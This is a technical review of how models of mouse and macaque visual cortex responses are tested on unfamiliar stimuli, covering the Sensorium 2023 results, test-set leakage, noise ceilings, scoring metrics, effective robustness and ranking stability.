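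The winning model, DwiseNeuro, was very probably trained on them too. Baikulov divided all the available labelled data from all ten mice into seven parts, then trained each of seven models on six parts and checked it on the remaining one. In the appendix to the retrospective by Turishcheva and colleagues, the team behind the runner-up, Dynamic-V1FM, reports using the narrower "training set of ten mice", which contains only natural film. The organisers trained their own baseline models on the five new mice alone.

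| Model | Mice used for training | Trained on responses to the unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|
| DwiseNeuro | Ten | Very probably |
| Dynamic-V1FM | Ten | Apparently not |
| ViV1T | Ten | Yes |
| Three baselines | Five new mice | No |

"Out-of-distribution" therefore has two meanings in the bonus track. For the baselines, and apparently for Dynamic-V1FM, no part of the model had been trained on these types of stimulus. For ViV1T, and probably for DwiseNeuro, the shared core had been trained on other mice's responses to them, but the readouts for the new mice's neurons had been trained only on responses to natural film.

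How much this helps depends on what the core learns. The invented neuron from earlier responds to edge density, but its responses to natural film can't be used to tell whether it follows edges or contrast. Suppose the core is also trained on similar neurons in the original mice, including their responses to gratings that separate the two features. If none of the neurons' responses depend on contrast, the core might represent edge density and discard contrast. The new neuron's readout could then use only edge density. If the core keeps both features, fitting the readout to natural film still doesn't determine which one it uses, so it could rely on contrast as a shortcut.

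Both versions of the test are useful. A laboratory might well train a core on many kinds of stimulus in a few animals, then show later animals only film. ViV1T's score is relevant to that plan, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would predict responses to a type of stimulus for which nobody has recorded any.

The simplest way to separate the two would be to train the same model twice, with and without the original mice's responses to the unfamiliar stimulus types, and submit both versions. The difference in score would show how much the extra responses contributed. Organisers of a future contest could require this of any team that uses those responses.

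### The results

Of the 44 registered teams, 22 submitted entries. All 22 entered the main track, making 134 submissions, and five also entered the bonus track, making 29. The same three teams took the first three places in both. Turishcheva and colleagues ranked entries by single-trial correlation, which compares the predictions with responses to individual showings of a stimulus. For the bonus track, they calculated this correlation for each type of unfamiliar stimulus and averaged the five results. They also reported the correlation between the predictions and each neuron's average response.

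| Model | Films, single trial | Unfamiliar types, single trial | Films, average response | Unfamiliar types, average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DwiseNeuro | 0.291 | 0.221 | 0.542 | 0.429 |
| Dynamic-V1FM | 0.265 | 0.183 | 0.493 | 0.336 |
| ViV1T | 0.243 | 0.178 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Ensemble baseline | 0.197 | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.241 |
| Factorised baseline | 0.164 | 0.121 | 0.321 | 0.223 |
| GRU baseline | 0.106 | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.106 |

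DwiseNeuro beat the strongest baseline by 48% on natural films and by about 70% on the unfamiliar stimulus types. Based on this, the organisers suggested that models that better predict responses to natural scenes also generalise better. In absolute terms, the two gains were almost the same, at 0.094 and 0.092. The percentage is higher on the unfamiliar types because the baseline scored lower on them.

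The gain also doesn't measure how much better the winning design is, because DwiseNeuro was trained on twice as many mice and probably on responses to the unfamiliar types as well. If those responses were a large advantage, the models that used them should keep more of their accuracy on the unfamiliar types relative to films. The generalisation ratios, calculated from the single-trial scores, are 0.76 for DwiseNeuro and 0.73 for ViV1T, against 0.69 for Dynamic-V1FM, which is the expected order. But the factorised baseline has a ratio of 0.74 without having been trained on any such responses, so the ratios don't show whether the responses were a large advantage.

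The ratios are also unstable. On the live test, where the unfamiliar types come from different mice, the factorised baseline scored 0.177 on films and 0.112 on the unfamiliar types, a ratio of only 0.63. The ensemble baseline's ratio was similar on both tests, at 0.62 and 0.65. With one or two mice for each type, a difference of several hundredths between two models' ratios could easily come from the choice of animals.

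The same uncertainty affects the ranking. On unfamiliar types, the ensemble baseline led the factorised baseline by 0.016 in the live test and by 0.008 in the final one. Second and third place in the bonus track were 0.005 apart, which is less than the change in that lead, so the gap is weak evidence that the second-placed model was better. DwiseNeuro's lead of 0.038 over the runner-up is stronger evidence that it was the better model. Only five teams competed, so we can't infer much about how well other approaches would have done.

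### How the winning models differ from the baselines

All six models have a shared core and a separate readout for each mouse's neurons. The GRU baseline processes each frame separately, then passes the features to a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from one moment to the next. Every layer of the factorised baseline has one set of filters for patterns within a frame and another for changes between frames. The ensemble baseline averages the predictions of 14 factorised models.

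In the baselines, each neuron's readout takes features from a single learned position in the picture. The core's filters cover a limited area around that position, so distant parts of the picture have little or no influence on the neuron's predicted response. All three winning models give distant parts more influence.

DwiseNeuro keeps the factorised filters but adds position information to the features, then averages the features over the whole picture. Further layers, which Baikulov called the "cortex", combine these averages before the readout. Dynamic-V1FM and ViV1T replace the filters with transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to combine. ViV1T first relates the parts of each frame to one another, then relates successive moments. In Dynamic-V1FM, each neuron's readout also receives features at several levels of detail.

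Its success doesn't prove that mouse neurons collect visual information from the whole scene. The cores also received running speed and pupil measurements, and the organisers point out that the long-range connections may carry signals about the animal's behaviour instead.

Much of the improvement came from other sources. Baikulov recorded how DwiseNeuro's live score on films changed during the contest.

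| Change to DwiseNeuro | Live score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Early version | 0.19 |
| Better core, tuned settings and ten mice instead of five | 0.25 |
| No normalisation of the data | 0.27 |
| "Cortex" layers and training on spliced clips | 0.276 |
| Adjusted output function | 0.294 |
| Adjusted regularisation and batch size | 0.30 |

The output function, which keeps the predicted responses positive, raised the score three times as much as the "cortex" and the spliced clips together. The steps were added in one order, and each step's gain might differ in another. Still, a reader who saw only the final ranking could easily give the architecture too much credit.

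ViV1T comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its team kept the factorised baseline's readout, data preparation and training procedure to isolate the effect of the new core. But the published baseline was trained on data from five mice and ViV1T on data from ten, and ViV1T's entry averaged five models. The new core is therefore only one of at least three changes behind the increase from 0.164 to 0.243 on films.

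The organisers wanted new designs rather than more averaging, so they had set the ensemble baseline as the score to beat. All three winners still averaged several models, and Dynamic-V1FM averaged 31. The computing demands probably discouraged some teams. A single DwiseNeuro model took 12 hours to train on two professional graphics cards, and the organisers noted that free online services could no longer handle many of the models.

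### Whether teams overfitted the leaderboard

If a team's score fell more than the baselines' between the live and final tests, that would suggest the team had overfitted. On natural films, DwiseNeuro's score fell by 0.009, from 0.300 to 0.291, and Dynamic-V1FM's fell by 0.011, from 0.276 to 0.265. The ensemble and factorised baselines, whose scores the organisers had published in advance, fell by 0.009 and 0.013. Both winners' drops were within the baselines' range, so the final films were probably just a little harder.

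The result was the same in the bonus track. DwiseNeuro's score on the unfamiliar types rose slightly, from 0.217 to 0.221, and the ensemble baseline's rose from 0.128 to 0.129. With about six submissions per team in each track, competitors had little opportunity to overfit.

The comparison can't detect every leak. If an original mouse had seen the same films as a new mouse, its public responses covered both the live and the final films. Training on those responses could raise both scores together, leaving no gap between them.

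The 2022 results may contain an example of a leak that affected only the live test. In the stimulus-only track, the correlation scores of the three leading models rose from the live to the final test by about as much as those of the baselines. Willeke and colleagues also reported the share of explainable variance each model captured, a score that penalises predictions of the wrong size as well as the wrong pattern. This score rose for both baselines, by 0.010 and 0.006, but fell for all three leading models, by between 0.009 and 0.033.

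Tuning to the leaderboard would produce this result. So would training on the other mice's public responses to the live images, and the second-placed team did train on all seven mice. The drops are small and didn't affect the ranking, which used correlation on the final images, but they show why it was sensible to keep the final images out of every public recording.

### Secret and public test responses

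Researchers can also publish the test responses with the rest of the data and ask modellers not to train on them. This takes almost no work to maintain. Anyone can then re-evaluate an old model with a better metric, look at individual neurons, or find out which stripe widths cause the errors. A secret test usually returns only a few averages, which can show that a model fails but don't help its makers much in finding out why.

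Some models, such as OmniMouse, can use other neurons' activity as an input. The Sensorium organisers withhold the test responses of every neuron in the new mice, so such a model would have to do without that input. Releasing the responses of half the neurons would provide it, but would also reveal a good deal about the hidden half.

When the test responses are public, researchers can overfit to the test set even if they never train on it, by publishing whichever version of a model scores best. There is then no fresh final test to reveal the overfitting.

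Algonauts 2023 was a contest to predict human fMRI responses to photographs. In *What constitutes "cheating"?*, CYHSM (2023) asked the organisers whether entrants could use a script from the contest's forum to boost their test scores. The organisers replied that winning by overfitting would defeat the purpose of the challenge, and that winners would have to explain their modelling choices and provide code. They allowed entrants to use other data from the same experiment, but not brain responses to the test images.

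A ban on using the responses is harder to enforce than secrecy, because the organisers have to find violations in entrants' code. An entrant who downloaded the responses separately and used them only to choose between models might leave no trace in the code.

Submission limits are also unpopular near a deadline. In kadaj13 (2023), *Requesting increasing number of submissions per day*, an entrant asked the Algonauts organisers for more attempts per day. They refused and advised teams to choose their best models by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the released data and testing on the rest. Teams can choose models for unfamiliar stimuli this way only if the released data include such stimuli.

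The original Sensorium mice fill this gap. A modeller can train on film alone, use these mice's responses to the unfamiliar types to find out where the model goes wrong, and then test the model independently on the new mice. The accidentally released recordings are more useful this way than as additional training data, because they allow the detailed analysis that a secret test prevents. Modellers who want to train on some unfamiliar types can still leave out one type entirely, such as random dot motion, and test on that.

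Someone has to maintain a hidden test after the competition ends. The Algonauts Project (2023) froze its official leaderboard in July 2023 and opened a second phase with no closing date, and its page was still online in April 2026. The Sensorium organisers likewise promised to keep their data and scoring website available. But hiding the responses gradually becomes less protective when a test stays open for years, because later teams can submit far more often than the original entrants could and start from models that earlier scores helped to select.

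Freezing the old ranking prevents new submissions from changing it, but the hidden responses have still been used for scoring and are no longer a fresh test. Organisers can create a new test by recording more animals, which is expensive, or by leaving part of the original recordings unscored until a later round. That part needs to include every unfamiliar stimulus type, with responses from several animals for each. Before releasing the public files, someone also needs to open them and check that the reserved responses are missing.

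## Scoring predictions across test sets that differ in noise and range

A model can score lower on unfamiliar stimuli even if it predicts the responses to them equally well. The neurons may respond to those stimuli less consistently, or the stimuli may all evoke much the same response and leave little variation to predict. Before attributing a lower score to the model, a researcher needs to know how noisy each test set is and how widely its responses range.

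### Single presentations and averages

Let $r_{ij}$ be a neuron's recorded response to stimulus $i$ on repeat $j$, and let $\hat r_{ij}$ be the model's prediction. In a film, each frame counts as a stimulus. The prediction can differ between repeats if the model also receives the animal's behaviour. Single-trial correlation, which decided the Sensorium rankings, compares the two on every presentation:

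$$\rho_{\text{st}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-\bar r)(\hat r_{ij}-\bar{\hat r})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij}-\bar r)^2\,\sum_{i,j}(\hat r_{ij}-\bar{\hat r})^2}}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\bar{\hat r}$ are averages over the whole test set. For the correlation to average, researchers first average the responses and predictions over the repeats of each stimulus:

$$\rho_{\text{ta}}=\frac{\sum_{i}(\bar r_i-\bar r)(\bar{\hat r}_i-\bar{\hat r})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i}(\bar r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_{i}(\bar{\hat r}_i-\bar{\hat r})^2}}$$

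Turishcheva and colleagues left the first 50 frames out of both scores, because models that rely on earlier frames need a run-up.

The correlation to average rises with the number of repeats, which can differ between two test sets in the same study. In Gifford and colleagues' study, participants saw each natural test image three times but most synthetic images only twice, so the averages for the synthetic images retain more noise.

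### Estimating the noise ceiling

Let $S$ be the variance, across stimuli, of a neuron's true average response. This is the signal that a model of the stimulus could predict. Let $N$ be the variance of the noise on a single presentation. An average over $n$ repeats then has variance $S+N/n$, and the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach with it is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/n}}$$

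One way to estimate this ceiling is to divide the repeats into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages. The result, the split-half reliability $h$, is too low for the full dataset because each half has only $n/2$ repeats. The Spearman-Brown correction estimates how well two full sets of $n$ repeats would agree:

$$c=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

Two such sets would both contain noise, but a perfect model's predictions contain none. The ceiling is therefore the square root of $c$, and the normalised correlation is

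$$\rho_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{ta}}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

Suppose a model has raw scores of 0.30 on familiar stimuli and 0.20 on unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar stimuli | Unfamiliar stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| After Spearman-Brown correction | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Noise ceiling (square root) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Raw correlation | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Normalised correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

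Noise can explain the whole drop in the model's raw score, because the normalised scores are equal. The ratio of the raw scores is 0.67, so without normalisation the model would appear to have lost a third of its accuracy.

There are many ways to divide the repeats into halves (92,378 for 20 repeats), and each gives a slightly different answer. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, showed how to avoid the splitting by estimating the signal variance directly. If $R_j$ is the series of responses on repeat $j$, then

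$$\hat S=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_j R_j\right)-\sum_j\operatorname{Var}(R_j)}{n(n-1)},\qquad \rho_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar r_i,\hat r_i)}{\sqrt{\hat S\,\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i)}}$$

The first formula works because the signal is the same on every repeat and adds up, while independent noise partly cancels.

Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, correct the squared correlation instead. Write $a_i$ for the prediction for stimulus $i$ minus the average prediction, $b_i$ for the neuron's average response to it minus the overall average, $m$ for the number of stimuli, and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the estimated noise variance. Their estimate is

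$$\hat\rho^2=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i b_i\right)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n}(m-1)\sum_i a_i^2}$$

Without the two subtracted terms, this is the ordinary squared correlation. In a simulation with 362 stimuli, four repeats and a signal half as large as the noise, a perfect model's squared correlation averaged 0.67 before correction and 1.00 after. The formula assumes that the noise is equally large for every stimulus, which is roughly true after taking the square root of spike counts. It also assumes that the responses are independent, so it doesn't suit neighbouring frames of a film.

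### Ceilings that are too low or too general

The square root is easy to forget. In the example above, dividing the raw scores by 0.36 and 0.16 would give 0.83 and 1.25, so the model would seem to do better on the unfamiliar stimuli and to score higher there than a perfect model. Pospisil and Bair tested a published method that has the same error, because it divides the squared correlation by the square of the Spearman-Brown value. When a simulated model explained half of the true variance and the signal was weak, this method gave an average score of 1.04.

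Madan and colleagues' description of their MacaqueITBench score appears to match this method. The effect on their generalisation ratios depends on which images they used to estimate the ceiling. If they used all the images in a session, the ceiling cancels out and the ratio isn't corrected for differences in noise. If they estimated a separate ceiling for each test set, the ratio is too high wherever responses to the unfamiliar images were less reliable, and the true losses are larger than reported.

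*Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* defines its ceiling differently, as how well each of 20 repeats predicts the average of the other 19. That average still contains some noise, so the ceiling is too low. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is about 0.165 of single-presentation variance, although a perfect model could explain 0.20.

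Each test set needs its own ceiling, because the same neurons can respond more reliably to one kind of stimulus than to another. Pospisil and Bair measured the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in public calcium recordings of mouse visual cortex. The median was 0.02 for natural images and 0.01 for gratings. With ten repeats, these ratios give ceilings of 0.41 and 0.30. A model that predicted both kinds of stimulus perfectly would therefore have a raw generalisation ratio of only 0.74.

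### When the responses cover a narrower range

A narrower range of responses lowers the correlation because the same errors then take up a larger share of the variation.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate under some simple assumptions. Suppose each recorded response is the prediction plus an error, the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, and they have the same variance in both test sets. If the standard deviation of the predicted part is $k$ times as large in the second test set, a correlation of $\rho$ becomes

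$$\rho'=\frac{k\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+k^2\rho^2}}$$

With $\rho=0.70$ and $k=0.5$, the new correlation is 0.44. The explained variance drops from 0.49 to 0.19, though the errors are no larger. The recorded responses, which include the errors, still have about 80% of their former standard deviation, so the change may not be obvious from a plot.

In a real experiment, unlike this illustration, the errors would probably change too. Noise in spike counts tends to rise with the firing rate, so a set of weak responses will often be less noisy.

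Dividing by a noise ceiling removes only part of the effect, because the ceiling accounts for variation between repeats but not for the model's systematic errors. Suppose the error variance of 0.51 in the example consists of 0.36 from noise and 0.15 from systematic errors.

| | Wide range | Narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the model predicts | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Variance from the model's mistakes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
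| Variance from noise | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Raw correlation | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Normalised correlation | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The normalised score still falls by almost a quarter. It would stay the same only if the model itself had no error, in which case the score would be 1 in both columns.

A model may score lower on unfamiliar stimuli because the responses to them vary less. A researcher can check for this by choosing familiar test stimuli whose responses have the same spread as those to the unfamiliar stimuli, and scoring the model on them. If the score falls just as far, the narrower range is enough to explain the drop. The researcher should choose the stimuli using half of the repeats and score the model on the other half, because otherwise the same noise would affect both the choice and the score.

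Whether to correct for range depends on how the model will be used. Someone who wants to know which of 50 similar gratings a neuron prefers needs the model to predict small differences in response, so a low correlation on those gratings is a valid reason to doubt the model for that use.

### Errors of gain and offset

If a neuron fires 2, 4 and 6 spikes to three images and a model predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1. The model has the right pattern, but its predictions are too high on average (an offset error) and vary too little (a gain error). Correlation ignores both. Mean squared error, the average of $(r-\hat r)^2$, includes them:

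$$\text{MSE}=(\bar r-\bar{\hat r})^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_{\hat r})^2+2\sigma_r\sigma_{\hat r}(1-\rho)$$

The first term comes from the offset, the second from the difference in spread, and the third from the mismatch in pattern. The second term is rarely zero even in a good model, because training on squared error pulls uncertain predictions toward the mean, giving them a smaller spread than the responses.

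Schoppe and colleagues give an example in which the scores disagree. A neuron's firing rate rises and falls once a second, by 1 spike per second around an average of 10. Models A and B both predict two cycles a second. Model A's prediction varies by 2 spikes per second around an average of 10, and Model B's varies by 1 around an average of 100. The table includes signal power explained, an older score that divides the variance a model accounts for by the signal variance. The table's numbers follow from the formulas if the recording has no noise.

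| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Signal power explained | −4 | −1 |
| Mean squared error | 2.5 | 8,101 |

Model B scores better on signal power explained, though its predictions are always off by at least 88 spikes per second. Schoppe and colleagues prefer correlation as the main score because adding a constant can correct an offset and multiplying by a constant can correct the gain, but a wrong pattern can't be corrected so simply.

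Their argument is weaker for unfamiliar stimuli. To find the right constant and multiplier, a researcher needs measured responses to those stimuli, which the model may be meant to replace. If a digital twin predicts twice the true response to gratings, a simulated experiment that compares gratings with photographs will give the wrong result, however high the correlation within each type.

But a change in gain may come from the experiment's design. Gifford and colleagues showed the natural scenes for longer than the synthetic images, and longer presentations usually give stronger fMRI responses. They chose correlation because this difference in strength doesn't affect it.

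Researchers can report both kinds of score, as *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity* does with mean squared error and normalised correlation. Mean squared error has its own drawbacks. It depends on the units, neurons with high firing rates dominate its average, and it includes noise. A score that Cadena and colleagues used, the fraction of explainable variance explained, deals with all three by subtracting the noise variance and dividing by what is left of the response variance:

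$$\text{FEVE}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}-\hat\sigma^2}{\operatorname{Var}(r)-\hat\sigma^2}$$

For single presentations with low spike counts, likelihood is often a better choice. It measures how probable the recorded counts are according to the model. If the model predicts an average of $\lambda_i$ spikes and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_i\left(r_i\ln\lambda_i-\lambda_i-\ln r_i!\right)$$

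Squared error penalizes a miss of three spikes equally whether the model predicted 1 spike or 100, but the miss is much stronger evidence against the model when it predicted 1. Poisson likelihood accounts for this difference. It suits spike counts, but calcium and fMRI signals need a different distribution.

### Behaviour and the ceiling

Noise ceilings count all variation between repeats as noise, an assumption that *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* states. But a model that receives running speed and pupil size can predict some of that variation. Suppose the stimulus accounts for 20% of the variance on single presentations, measured behaviour for 10%, and noise for 70%. The ceiling from repeats would be a correlation of $\sqrt{0.20}=0.45$, but a model with behavioural inputs could reach $\sqrt{0.30}=0.55$.

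To find the higher ceiling, researchers would need to know the most variance that behaviour could explain. They can't learn this by repeating stimuli, because a mouse never behaves exactly the same way twice. Any estimate has to come from another model of how behaviour affects the neurons, and there is no agreed one. Correlation to average avoids part of the problem, because averaging removes much of the variation due to behaviour. Turishcheva and colleagues point out that this metric therefore doesn't measure how well a model accounts for that variation.

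Behavioural inputs can also make generalisation look better than it is. In the example, suppose the model's visual predictions are perfect for films and useless for gratings, while its predictions from behaviour are perfect for both. Its single-trial correlation would be 0.55 on films and $\sqrt{0.10}=0.32$ on gratings, a ratio of 0.58. For correlation to average over ten repeats, the ratio would be 0.22. Reporting the score of a model that receives only behaviour would reveal this.

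The task can have a similar effect in human experiments. Gifford and colleagues showed participants the synthetic images during two different tasks and estimated one ceiling from both. Real effects of the task therefore count as noise, and the researchers warn that this may underestimate the signal.

### Ratio, difference and effective robustness

We can compare a model's in-distribution score, $s_{\text{in}}$, with its out-of-distribution score, $s_{\text{out}}$, using the generalisation ratio $s_{\text{out}}/s_{\text{in}}$ or the difference $s_{\text{in}}-s_{\text{out}}$.

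Effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but it started much higher, so one would expect it to be well ahead. They therefore estimate $\beta(x)$, the out-of-distribution score that ordinary models with an in-distribution score of $x$ usually reach, and subtract it:

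$$E=s_{\text{out}}-\beta(s_{\text{in}})$$

In these invented results, ordinary models follow the line $\beta(x)=1.2x-0.22$.

| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Ratio | Difference | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.70 | **0.09** | 0.14 | **+0.07** |
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 | **0.08** | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.83** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

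Model C has the best ratio, B has the smallest difference, and A has the highest effective robustness. C is the best choice for predicting responses to the unfamiliar stimuli because it scores highest on them. Effective robustness is more useful for testing whether a training method helps with unfamiliar stimuli beyond making the model better in general.

A model can have high effective robustness even if its training lowered its accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers trained to resist images altered to fool them. On difficult video frames, these classifiers scored an average of 6.7 percentage points higher than expected. But those with the ResNet-50 design were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the same frames than ResNet-50 classifiers without this training.

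The result also depends on the models used to fit $\beta$. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 standard classifiers, after converting each accuracy $x$ to $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ to make the relation linear. This conversion doesn't work for correlations of zero or below, so neural modellers need to fit a line to the untransformed correlations or use another transformation. They also need enough models, because with only the five teams in the Sensorium bonus track and three related baselines, one unusual model could shift the line considerably.

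A line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on new data may fit most models but not the weakest. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that simple classifiers with low accuracy fell near the line on some new test sets but not on others. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on the new data. Neural recordings are noisy, and models can use shortcuts such as contrast in natural stimuli, so modellers should plot the scores before relying on a line.

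The choice of in-distribution test can reverse the conclusion too. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models mostly seemed more robust when the in-distribution test set came from ImageNet, while the ImageNet models did when it came from YFCC. Each group scored lower on the other group's in-distribution test, which lowered the score expected of it on shifted data and made it look more robust.

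One solution is to predict the out-of-distribution score from both in-distribution scores. In one comparison, the apparent advantage of ImageNet models on a set of small images fell from 3.91 percentage points to 0.56. The same problem could arise in neuroscience if some models were trained on natural film and others on photographs.

### Averaging over neurons and stimulus types

Turishcheva and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each neuron before averaging, and gave the five unfamiliar types equal weight.

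If a neuron fires about 2 spikes to dots and 10 to gratings, a model that predicts only those two averages will have a high correlation when the types are pooled but a correlation of zero within each type. However, if each type is scored separately, a model could swap the two averages without lowering its scores. Reporting the average prediction and the average response for each type would reveal the swap.

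The order of averaging matters for ratios as well. Suppose one neuron's score falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on unfamiliar stimuli and another's rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25 and suggest the model does better there. The ratio of the average scores is 0.62, which is more sensible because it gives little weight to a neuron the model could barely predict on familiar stimuli.

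A few extreme values can also dominate an average. In one of Schoppe and colleagues' experiments, replacing negative values with zero raised the average signal power explained over 77 neurons from 15% to over 19%. This replacement usually raises a model's score most where the model does worst, so it can hide part of a drop in performance. Pospisil and Bair's estimate exceeds 1 about half the time for a perfect model, so capping it at 1 would pull the average below the true value.

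### Excluding unreliable neurons

Normalised scores become erratic when the ceiling is close to zero. Pospisil and Bair estimated a normalised score of 1.81 for one neuron with very weak tuning to the direction of moving dots. Their estimate for another neuron was a plausible 0.59, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 1, so the recording contained almost no information about the model. In the mouse calcium recordings, about 37% of neurons had no reliable tuning to the gratings and about 25% had none to the natural images, even with about 50 repeats.

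Researchers therefore often exclude neurons below some threshold. They should score the same neurons on both test sets, or the comparison will be between different neurons as well as different stimuli. When Gifford and colleagues compared the two test sets, they kept only the points on the brain's surface where the ceiling, expressed as a share of variance, was above 0.3 for both. Applying the threshold to separate recordings, such as the validation set, is also safer, because a neuron can pass if its noise happens to agree between repeats.

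Excluding neurons can also hide cases where the model predicts responses that don't occur. Suppose a neuron doesn't respond to gratings, but the model predicts strong responses to some of them. The neuron has no signal for gratings, so it fails the threshold and the model's mistake doesn't count toward the score. Researchers can catch this by reporting mean squared error for the excluded neurons.

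### Uncertainty across animals

With thousands of neurons, even a tiny difference between two models can look certain. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* resamples the recorded neurons with replacement 10,000 times and counts how often one model has the higher average. This shows whether the result would hold for other neurons like those recorded, but not whether it would hold in another animal, because an animal's alertness, eye movements and recording quality affect all the neurons recorded from it.

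Madan and colleagues calculated their error bars over 109 sessions from only seven monkeys. If the scores differed only between monkeys and each monkey had the same number of sessions, the correct error bars would be about four times as wide. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole animals first, then neurons within each animal. Resampling is of little use with only two mice for each unfamiliar stimulus type, as in Sensorium's final test, so it is better to report both mice's scores.

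Another problem with resampling the repeats is that drawing the same repeat more than once leaves fewer distinct repeats to average. This makes the resampled data noisier than the original and can make the confidence intervals too low. Pospisil and Bair simulated a neuron with 40 stimuli, four repeats and a true squared correlation of 0.91. The intervals should have contained the true value 80% of the time, but nearly all lay entirely below it.

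### What to report

At a minimum, a report of an out-of-distribution test should state:

- how the test stimuli differ from the training stimuli, and any differences in task, timing or session
- the raw score on both test sets, separately for each stimulus type, and whether it is a correlation or a squared correlation
- whether the score uses single presentations or averages, and the number of repeats in each test set
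- the noise ceiling for each test set, with its formula
- the spread of the responses in each test set, and the errors of gain and offset
- whether the model received behavioural inputs, and the score from behaviour alone
- the rule for excluding neurons, the data used to apply it, and how many neurons remained
- the order of averaging over neurons, stimulus types and animals
- the number of animals and the score for each
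- for effective robustness, the models used to fit the baseline and how well the line fits them

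## Whether tests on unfamiliar stimuli rank models differently

A modeller who only wanted the best model could skip the extra recordings if tests on unfamiliar stimuli always ranked models in the same order as ordinary tests. The Sensorium 2023 results suggest that the order barely changes, since the same three teams led on both natural films and unfamiliar stimuli. But Madan and colleagues found that the ranking of their eight networks changed drastically from one kind of shift to another.

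Both can be true, because two tests may agree about a large pool of models and still disagree about many pairs within it. Suppose the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of $\rho$ across models. If two models' in-distribution scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the chance that the other test puts them in the same order is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

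where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\rho=0.8$, a strong correlation, the chances are:

| Gap between the in-distribution scores | Chance of the same order on unfamiliar stimuli |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 57% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% |

Small gaps between models are common. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of models predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of each other. The in-distribution test is a poor guide to which of two such models will do better on unfamiliar stimuli.

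### Thirty-eight networks and macaque V4

Ren and Bashivan made the broadest comparison of pretrained networks. Their natural set had 640 greyscale pictures, each showing a computer-rendered object, such as a car, a face or a fruit, at a random position, size and angle on an unrelated background photograph. They fitted each network's readouts to V4 responses to some of these pictures, then tested the models on held-out pictures from the set and on synthetic patterns.

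The 38 networks scored between 0.68 and 0.84 on natural images and between 0.35 and 0.61 on synthetic ones. Networks that scored higher on natural images also tended to score higher on synthetic ones. The synthetic scores were spread over a wider range (0.26, against 0.16 for natural images), which makes differences between networks easier to see as long as the synthetic scores aren't much noisier.

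The ResNet-50 model predicted 85% of sites with a correlation above 0.6 on natural images, but only 38% on synthetic ones. Its correlation was below 0.4 at 40% of sites on synthetic images and at none on natural images. Noise can't explain correlations this low, because the researchers showed each image 31 to 51 times and kept only sites with an internal consistency above 0.7. If internal consistency here means ordinary split-half reliability, a perfect model would reach at least $\sqrt{0.7}=0.84$ at every site. However, the natural and synthetic results may describe different sites, because 224 sites passed the threshold for natural images and only 145 for synthetic ones.

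A network that ranks low on the synthetic images may still have the right features. A readout fitted to those images predicted the responses to them better than one fitted to natural images did, though it barely transferred to the natural images. The natural images may be too alike to identify the right combination of features.

The choice of layer also affects the ranking. In ResNet-50, many layers predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but later layers often did much better on synthetic images. The best layer for synthetic images was on average 1.29 layers later than the best one for natural images. Modellers usually choose the layer that scores best on natural images, so when an early layer narrowly beats a late one, choosing it can lower the network several places in the ranking on synthetic images.

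Ren and Bashivan then compared networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| Change to the network or model | Natural images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 layers instead of 18 | Better | Better |
| Twice as many units per layer in ResNet-50 | Better | Better |
| Training on a larger collection than ImageNet | Worse | Worse |
| Moderate adversarial training | Better | Mostly better, with large gains at some sites |
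| Combining predictions from several networks | 3.3% better | 1.6% better |
| Momentum Contrast instead of labelled training | No significant gain | Much better |

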